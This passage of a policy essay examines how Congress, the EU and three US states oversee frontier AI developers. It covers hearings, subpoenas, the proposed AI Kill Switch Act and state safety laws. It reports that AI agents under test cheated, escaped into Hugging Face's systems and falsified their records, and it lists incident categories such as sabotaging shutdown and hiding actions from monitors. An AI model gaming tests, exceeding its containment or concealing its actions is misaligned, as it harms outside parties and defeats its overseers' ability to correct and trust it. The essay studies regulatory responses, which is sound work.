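The subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September. Hawley said Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined his invitation (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). A day earlier, OpenAI's Greg Brockman had been at the White House with the heads of other AI companies to sign voluntary safety principles.

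No one from OpenAI testified, so the senators questioned outsiders. Chris Painter, METR's president, went through the figures that METR had published five weeks earlier. He described the attack on Hugging Face as an offshoot of the agents' larger effort to cheat on the test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI models, called the recent incidents "warning shots" and recommended independent evaluation throughout a model's development. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that nobody in government knew how many incidents had gone unreported, and none of the witnesses could tell him.

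The senators disagreed about what to do. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, both feared that slowing down would help China. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so tightly, would let rogue agents operate freely. Hawley wanted to make companies liable for recklessly designing agents and users liable for recklessly deploying them. He had outlined a bill in a newspaper the day before the hearing, but it was unclear when he would introduce it, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The hearing ended with no agreement on next steps, according to Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (2026).

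Hawley's deadline passed the next day. Neither he nor OpenAI appears to have published an answer to the 16 questions, and there is no sign that he followed up with a subpoena.

### Why the majority decides who must answer

Any member of Congress can write a letter, but the recipient can ignore it. Only a committee or subcommittee can issue a subpoena, either by a vote or through its chair where the rules allow it. The majority party holds the chairs and most of the seats. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, explains that House Democrats therefore could not call a hearing, summon Altman or demand any documents in August, when Republicans controlled both chambers.

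They therefore needed help from the other party. On 10 August, 19 members wrote to the Republican House Speaker, Mike Johnson, asking for hearings with Altman and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei. Johnson's spokesman did not respond to MeriTalk's questions about the letter. Johnson had met Altman in June, when Altman was urging Congress to fund AI testing instead of requiring approval for new models. Johnson called the meeting very productive.

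But Hawley was in the majority and still did not get Altman to appear. The power to compel a witness makes little difference unless the chair uses it or at least threatens to.

The same Congress treated Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, differently. In late October 2026 the New York Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a close relationship with a woman whom US intelligence officials considered a Chinese asset. Her former employer, a large Nvidia customer, was already facing allegations that it had helped restricted chips reach China. Three Republican chairs in the House asked Huang for a briefing on 4 November. On 12 November they wrote again to request a recorded interview on 1 December. They gave him until the evening of 13 November to agree, "or a subpoena will be issued" (The Vanguard USA, 2026). They sent Nvidia's general counsel the same ultimatum for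 an interview on 2 December.

One of the chairs told reporters that same day that Huang had agreed to testify. Huang had just resigned from Nvidia, and when the board reinstated him on 23 November, a spokesperson for the House Intelligence Committee said it "changes nothing". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists his testimony as still scheduled at the start of December, along with a Senate Banking Committee hearing on the 3rd. The chairs had taken 27 days to get from a first request to the date of a transcribed interview.

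The Nvidia affair differed from the OpenAI case in that it involved suspected espionage and existing export controls, and it angered both parties. Senators at the OpenAI hearing were divided over whether the government should restrain AI companies at all. Still, the chairs got Huang's attention without a new law or technical expertise, by setting a deadline of at most a day and a half and saying what would happen when it passed.

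The midterm elections of 3 November will move this power to the Democrats, who won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. Hawley will lose his chair when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, joked that somebody would have to plant new forests for all the subpoenas. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the investigations that lawmakers have promised. These cover AI companies, data centres, surveillance and ties between the White House and industry, but many of the latest entries concern Nvidia. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups also want to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

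The Hugging Face inquiry will therefore have to compete for time and staff with a scandal that is fresher and easier to explain. Democrats also have not decided who would run it. Some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against a select committee on AI because it would take work from their own committees, and a proposed joint House-Senate committee is just as uncertain. Subpoenas may also be hard to enforce. If a witness defies one, the chamber can vote to hold the witness in contempt, but the Justice Department, which answers to President Trump, decides whether to prosecute. Congress can also sue to enforce a subpoena, but that tends to be slow.

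### Compulsion from outside Congress

Other public bodies were quicker to use compulsion. On 5 October, five days after Altman's absence from the Senate, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations testified under oath to the New York City Council. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’ in NYC hearing* (2026) reports that Menin could not get a direct answer on who would be liable if a model killed someone, and that none of the companies would put a number on the risk of a catastrophe. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away even after the city issued a subpoena. The threat of subpoenas got most of the witnesses to attend, which the Senate had not managed, but it did not make their testimony informative.

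California went further, and at the end of September its attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and other security incidents at the company. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information and that it had strengthened its safeguards and notified the affected organizations. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

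The advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had already sued OpenAI in a California court on 29 September, seeking an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit". In October, the Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

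A lawsuit could eventually produce the records Casar asked for, because each side in a civil case can demand documents from the other and a judge can enforce the demand. The suit also tests how well liability works, and Shavell thought it worked badly where harm is hard to trace. OpenAI told the public that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were its own, and a less forthcoming developer might never have been sued.

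### Two assessments of the inquiry

OpenAI maintains that it has already accounted for the incident. When Hawley and Senator Chris Van Hollen made their requests public in September, OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans replied that the company had "conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report" (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). OpenAI also urged Congress to pass mandatory national rules, including testing standards and a duty to report incidents (Business Standard, *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*).

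OpenAI invited METR back twice to fill gaps that METR's researchers had pointed out, and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR considers the review an excellent precedent. Legislators could quote damaging details in September because OpenAI had let reviewers collect them in August. However, OpenAI decided which weeks the reviewers could study, and it had more to disclose afterward. In late September, while still reviewing its models' activity, it revealed that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

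Mother Jones described Hawley's investigation as "a mild concession to growing opposition toward the AI industry" and doubted that it would lead to meaningful regulation. Its main evidence was that most AI bills had never reached a committee vote and that OpenAI had already given House members an incomplete reply. The magazine disclosed that its parent organization is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Some advocates were milder, calling the investigation an important step but "only a start", according to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* (2026).

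The record since September mostly supports the critics. The House committee that investigated Boeing found the 2012 simulator test, which the company had never reported to its regulator. Hawley's inquiry has produced nothing comparable in public, and most of what senators heard on 30 September about the attack was already in METR's report. But the inquiry may have been more than a gesture, because Hawley asked for the right documents and the next chair could subpoena them.

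### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would give the government emergency powers over AI systems. The attack certainly helped the bill politically, but drafting had begun before OpenAI revealed its part. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before the disclosure.

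The bill would apply to companies that offer advanced AI systems to others and earned at least $500 million from those systems in the previous year. A system qualifies if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security would have to write rules requiring these companies to maintain the ability to cut off users, suspend a system or shut it down. A company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. After determining that an incident had occurred, the department could order the company to act, up to and including a full shutdown. The order would stay in force during any appeal, and defying it could cost the company $20 million a day.

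Lieu defended the bill with a standard argument for ex ante control, writing that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". On 12 June the Commerce Department had used an export control directive to force Anthropic's two most powerful models offline because it considered their safeguards too weak. Lieu objected that officials had to improvise with a trade instrument that offered no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

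The difficulty lies in the definition of an incident. It has four branches:

- an AI system sabotages an instruction to shut it down;
- it causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through conduct its developer did not intend;
- it conceals its actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

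The last two fit METR's findings closely, since the agents pursued a plan of their own and falsified their records. But all four apply only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents began their attack during a structured test. (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Fox News concluded that the bill would probably not have covered the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raised the same doubt and pointed out that the bill targets systems offered to the public, while the attack used an unreleased OpenAI model.

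The bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", so a lawyer could argue that the red-teaming exemption ended when the agents escaped into another company's systems. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing", which it does not define, so OpenAI would have had a respectable case for not reporting.

Some exemption is necessary. Developers provoke bad behaviour in tests to study it, and a duty to report every instance would overwhelm the department and might discourage testing. The drafters could keep the exemption for tests that stay contained and end it as soon as a model reaches a system outside the test.

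Even with that change, the reports might have come too late. If the reporting period had begun with the alert of 27 June, OpenAI's report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the agents began attacking Hugging Face. The reports would also go to the department rather than to Congress. The department would have to report to Congress only after issuing an emergency order, so members who wanted to know about a smaller incident would still have to request information by letter. The bill also exempts companies' non-public submissions from freedom of information laws. The department would gain its own power to subpoena companies, so an investigation would depend on a secretary whom the president appoints rather than on which party controls a committee.

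In late November the bill was pending in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before the new Congress met. If it did not become law by 3 January, it would lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, though they could then rewrite the exemption with the July attack in mind.

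## The EU AI Act: a law written before the technology settled

The European Union (EU) adopted the AI Act in 2024 to regulate AI across almost the whole economy, usually before a product reaches the market. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose such laws. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments sit, amend and pass them. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and national authorities enforce most of the rest. Parliament helped write the act and now oversees an office that belongs to the Commission.

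### Five years from proposal to enforcement

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as hiring, marking exams and controlling borders. A general-purpose model, which can mark an exam or write a computer program, did not fit this scheme because its developer does not build it for any one use.

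OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, while the bill was still under negotiation. The Council's version of December 2022 mentioned general-purpose systems but left most of the detail to the Commission. In June 2023 Parliament voted to put duties on the developers of the models themselves, and that December the negotiators agreed on two levels of duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it. If the model poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

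| Date | Step | Full months since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the act | 0 |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament votes for duties on general-purpose models | 25 |
| 1 August 2024 | Act enters into force | 39 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
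| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses apply (originally August 2026) | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products apply (originally August 2027) | 87 |

The duties on models applied 51 months after the Commission proposed the act, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until month 63, which was 44 months after ChatGPT's release. Little of this delay came from drafting the model rules, which negotiators agreed on within six months of Parliament's vote. The last 24 months came after the act was in force, because legislators gave developers a year to prepare and delayed the Commission's powers for another year. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

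The 2021 text illustrates Collingridge's dilemma, since its drafters acted before they knew which kind of AI would matter most. They could still add what they had missed because the bill had not yet passed. If they had finished it in 18 months, the EU would have needed a second law to cover ChatGPT.

### How the act is meant to stay current

Article 51 of the act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic, to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. By May 2026 it had not designated any model, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*.

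The threshold is practical because developers can count operations before anyone has tested the model. But it measures the computing used in training rather than the model's ability, so it becomes outdated as training methods improve. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If a model took 10^25 operations in 2024, an equally capable one in 2026 would take a ninth as many, about 1.1 × 10^24, and the presumption would not cover it. To allow for this, the act lets the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, a rule the Commission makes under a power given to it by the legislature.

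Article 97 sets out the procedure, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) restates with small changes. The Commission adopts the delegated act and sends it to Parliament and the Council, which have three months to object. Either can extend the period by another three. The act takes effect if neither objects in that time, or sooner if both say they will not. Under the EU treaties, Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, or 361 of 720, regardless of how many vote. It cannot amend the text. Either institution can revoke the Commission's power, but this does not affect delegated acts already in force.

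A new threshold could therefore take effect three to six months after the Commission adopted it, compared with 39 months for the act itself. In exchange, Parliament gives up the initiative. Members who think the threshold is too high have to wait for the Commission to lower it, and a change they dislike becomes law if they do nothing. Delegated acts can also change only certain parts of the act, including the threshold and the list of high-risk uses, so changing the duties themselves requires a new law.

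A code of practice contains the practical detail of the model duties. Independent experts drafted it for the AI Office, and developers can choose whether to sign it. The act required the code by 2 May 2025, but the Commission published it on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began. Parliament has no vote on such codes. During the drafting, several of the legislators who had negotiated the act protested that the code made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary, which they had never intended.

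The 2026 regulation loosened the procedure further. The Commission could previously approve a code through a formal legal act, but now it publishes its own assessment of whether the code is adequate. The European Union justifies this by the codes' limited legal effect, since signing one does not create a presumption of compliance. But developers can rely on an adequate code to demonstrate compliance, so its wording probably influences their conduct more than the few lines in the act do.

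The act also requires the Commission to review the law and report to Parliament and the Council. The Commission must check the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year, evaluate the AI Office's powers and resources by August 2028, and report on the whole act by August 2029 and every four years after that. It missed the first annual deadline, in August 2025, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026).

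The omission soon became embarrassing. In January 2026, after the chatbot Grok produced sexual images of real people without their consent, 57 members of Parliament called for a ban on tools that could do this. The ban took effect on 2 December, less than eleven months later. Legislators could act this quickly because they added the ban to a bill amending the act that was already before Parliament.

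### The digital omnibus

That bill was the "digital omnibus" on AI, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. Its main purpose was to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. These duties would start some months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and guidance were ready, and no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys.

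Parliament's lead negotiators, Arba Kokalari and Michael McNamara, wanted fixed dates, which would remove the Commission's discretion to start the duties earlier (Bertuzzi (2026), in *Leading EU lawmakers push for fixed AI Act deadlines*). The final regulation fixes the start at the Commission's two latest possible dates, delaying the duties by 16 months for the listed uses and by 12 months for AI in products.

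Parliament adopted its negotiating position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Support had fallen by the final vote on 16 June, with 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The Council approved the text on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal and six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. The EU can evidently legislate in eight months when a deadline is near and most members agree.

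Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, denied that the EU was "backing down from the rules" (TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*). She argued that companies needed standards and guidelines before the duties applied. According to the regulation, many member states had also been late to set up enforcement authorities. Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer, thought the old date was practically impossible to meet (The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*).

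Fundamental rights campaigners objected to both the contents of the omnibus and the procedure. Amnesty International's *Open Letter* complained that the Commission had gone far beyond the "technical changes" it had promised and had skipped basic democratic steps. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) criticised the omnibus from the opposite direction. Raposo thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU only gave itself more time without fixing this.

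Heidrich is probably right that the original date had become unrealistic. But the delay will have a permanent effect, because the act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. If an employer buys hiring software that first went on sale in November 2027, the software can stay outside the high-risk rules until its maker significantly changes the design. Under the old timetable, it would have had to comply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

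The two sides also fought over a public register. Some companies sell AI for a listed high-risk use but judge their product harmless enough to be exempt from the high-risk rules. The act made them register it, but the Commission wanted to drop that requirement. Parliament and the Council kept it but cut some of the information companies must enter. According to EDRi's *Open Letter* (2026), the institutions' positions left out the company's reason for exempting itself and the countries where it sells the product. A watchdog group could have used those entries to spot a doubtful exemption and raise a fire alarm. National authorities can still ask the company for its full assessment.

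### What Parliament learns from the AI Office

The AI Office is part of the Commission's technology department, so Parliament does not choose its director. Members can put questions to Virkkunen, invite officials to committees and use Parliament's share of control over the EU budget. They began organizing before the act was in force. According to CADE's *European Parliament forms joint working group to monitor AI Act implementation*, the committees for the internal market and for civil liberties formed the group because they were worried about how openly the office was recruiting staff and whether civil society would have a role. The group's co-chairs are McNamara, an Irish liberal, and Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat who helped steer the act through Parliament (Kroet, 2024).

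The group first met in October 2024. Its co-chairs reported back to committee nine times between January 2025 and February 2026, according to the European Parliament's list. On 4 February 2026, the group questioned the drafters of a code on labelling AI-generated content and then discussed the omnibus with Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director. In April the co-chairs invited members of national parliaments to two days of talks. These regular meetings are a form of police-patrol oversight.

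The group also hears from other enforcers. On 4 March it heard from Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the data protection supervisor who polices the EU institutions' own use of AI. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, Wiewiórowski (2026) recalled asking the institutions to look for banned practices and said they had reported none. Because the institutions had examined themselves, this is weak evidence that they had no banned practices. He also acknowledged that his office did not yet know whether it had the staff and technical skill to run a proper test programme for AI systems.

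In January 2025 the monitoring group was already complaining about a lack of staff and transparency, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament’s monitoring groups note lack of transparency and resources*. McNamara could act on this because he helped to lead both the group and Parliament's work on the omnibus. The final regulation entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the ordinary budget process. McNamara's double role also had a drawback, because he had already supported delaying parts of the act and so was not a neutral judge of whether the Commission was implementing it too slowly.

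In the spring of 2026, members found out how little the office could do without its enforcement powers. The Commission wanted access to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability worried European officials. By May it had held four or five meetings with Anthropic but still had no access. When Parliament's internal market committee held a hearing on 6 May, Sioli answered questions but Anthropic did not attend, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Unlike a congressional committee, the European Parliament cannot subpoena companies. Several members told the officials that the EU's rules were inadequate for such models, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

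One member asked how many officials worked on advanced models. Virkkunen replied that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, and that from August companies would have to provide information and, if necessary, access to their models (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in late July.

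The Commission has been less open about individual companies. It has not officially named the developers to which it sent safety questions in August, and in September it would not tell journalists which versions of the models were available in the EU. A regulator has good reason to keep a live inquiry confidential, and members of Parliament may have learned more in closed meetings. The refusal to say which versions were available is harder to defend, since that information is not normally secret.

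### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand technical documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine for a model developer is €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

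Less than a month earlier, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Commission officials told reporters at the end of July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had privately informed them of their hacking incidents before disclosing the incidents publicly (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Members of Congress appear to have had no such warning. Alexandra Geese, a German Green member of the European Parliament, argued that Article 55 of the act required OpenAI to report the attack (dpa-AFX's *EU-Abgeordnete fordern mehr Unabhängigkeit nach KI-Hack*). That duty had applied for almost a year, but companies could not yet be fined for breaching it. The duty may explain why the companies went to the Commission early, but they also knew that the Commission would soon be able to punish them.

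The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. In one, the office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models in use. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. The office might have missed these companies if it had waited for complaints.

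Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the 2026 regulation's rules for AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but it risks a fine if it answers misleadingly. A request by formal decision is binding. Mondaq describes the separate power over models in stronger terms, as a power to require developers to produce documents. Either way, the office began with its mildest option. If the answers are inadequate, it could next evaluate the models itself.

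In public the Commission took a harder line. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time" for the developers to get their models under control, and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). For now, it depends largely on what developers and outside evaluators tell it.

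In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) was the first to report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies under scrutiny. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which relays the report, the Commission had found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. At that point the Commission had requested information but had not found any infringement or imposed a fine.

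Whether it could do so over the Hugging Face attack is uncertain. The act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test, and at least one of the models involved was unreleased, so some lawyers think the act does not apply. A Commission official told Euronews that it can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

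The American AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap, since it exempts structured testing. The Commission's reading is sensible as policy, because an escaped model can do the same damage whether or not its developer has started selling it. But a company facing a large fine could challenge that reading before the EU's Court of Justice. If the company won, the EU would have to amend its act to close the gap, and Parliament would have to wait for the Commission to propose the amendment.

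## California, New York and Illinois: rules in advance with reports back to the state

Members of a US state legislature, unlike members of the European Parliament, can introduce bills themselves. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers. California's has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the other two begin to apply a year later. All three let companies write most of their own safety rules, but require them to publish those rules and report serious incidents to the state.

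### From mandated safeguards to published ones

California's first attempt, Senate Bill (SB) 1047, was stricter. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. It would have required developers of certain powerful models to maintain the ability to shut them down completely, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Developers would also have had to report incidents within 72 hours, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have created a Board of Frontier Models and required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year. Regulators could have adjusted the law's scope without a new statute, much as the European Commission can through delegated acts.

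In an unusual intervention, eight of California's members of Congress opposed the bill. It passed anyway, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after objections from the technology industry, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). In his veto message, Newsom criticized the bill for singling out the largest and most expensive models regardless of their use. He then convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency and incident reporting in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which they based on the motto "trust but verify".

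Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed their advice, though it still singled out the largest models. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025) lists the concessions Wiener had to make to opponents while the bill was in the legislature. The amendments removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and a power for the attorney general to change by regulation which developers the law covers. They also raised the revenue at which a company counts as large from $100 million to $500 million. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after vetoing the first one.

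Supporters of SB 53 see it as a way out of Collingridge's dilemma. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the law is meant to produce the evidence that later laws will need. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* supports it for a similar reason, that it leaves room to build rules around risks that have appeared. On either view, the law's success depends on what information reaches the people who would write the next one.

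### What SB 53 asks of developers

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, including incident reporting, but the law provides fines only for large ones.

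A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. A catastrophe is a single incident of a listed kind that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The listed kinds include help with making a biological weapon, a cyberattack that no human meaningfully supervises, and a model evading its developer's control.

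SB 53 does not define an acceptable level of risk. Each company sets its own limits in a framework, and the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation for breaking them. A company that sets strict limits therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises little. A company can change its limits if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. It must also publish a report on each new model, including a summary of the risk assessments if it is a large developer. It can publish the report on the day of release and does not need state approval for the model.

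A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

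The law also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not punish or silence employees who warn about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, but this covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Other employees must rely on older, more general laws. Protected employees can go to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone with authority inside the company. The act does not list the Legislature, although California's general whistleblower law may protect an employee who testifies to a committee. If a dismissed employee shows that the warning contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. McCubbins and colleagues described the same use of the burden of proof in drug regulation.

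No one routinely inspects companies under SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 therefore relies mostly on fire-alarm oversight, in which the state acts on reports of problems instead of looking for them, and the companies it regulates control many of those reports.

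### What the Legislature gets back

SB 53 provides for some later oversight by requiring three state bodies to report to the Legislature every year, starting around 1 January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services must report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must report on whistleblowers' reports. The Department of Technology must advise on whether the law's definitions need updating.

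The incident report may give legislators little more than a count of incidents, though. The office must combine the incidents, remove the companies' names, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Only a handful of companies train models this large, so even a bare description of an incident could identify the company.

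The report may also arrive late. Suppose a developer discovers a critical incident on 10 January 2027 and reports it on 25 January, the last day allowed. The Legislature might first learn of it, in anonymous form, in the yearly report of January 2028. The office or the attorney general may forward the original report sooner, but neither has to, and both must first "strongly consider" the risks of disclosure. Journalists and advocacy groups cannot easily inform legislators in the meantime, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law. By comparison, after the 737 MAX crashes, Congress made the FAA brief its committees every 90 days.

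Under the law, the Department of Technology advises only on the definitions that determine who is covered, which are those of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must prefer definitions that companies can apply before they start training and that outsiders can verify. It can only recommend changes, and the Legislature must pass a bill to adopt them. California's legislators therefore have more control than the European Parliament, which can only object to the Commission's changes, but they also have more work to do.

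The California Department of Technology's remit does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, which mattered more in the law's first year. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* also set a public comment deadline of 1 June 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

### New York and Illinois

In 2025, New York's legislature passed a much tougher version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act than the one that will take effect. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. She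 signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

The final act still differs from SB 53 in two ways that matter for oversight. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. New York is also setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law. The office can make rules, which the California agencies can do only on one narrow point. Large developers help fund the office, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, and it will assess them and report every year. Because the office can tighten the rules without going back to the legislature, legislators will have to oversee it.

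Illinois added the audits that California had dropped when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026, four days before OpenAI's agents began their attack. From 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check that it complies, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions rules on the auditor's access and publishing the results.

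| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 (frameworks and audits from 2028) |
| Annual revenue of a "large" developer | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Ordinary deadline for an incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
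| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Reports to legislators or the public | Three yearly reports to the Legislature | Yearly report by the new office | Published audit results |

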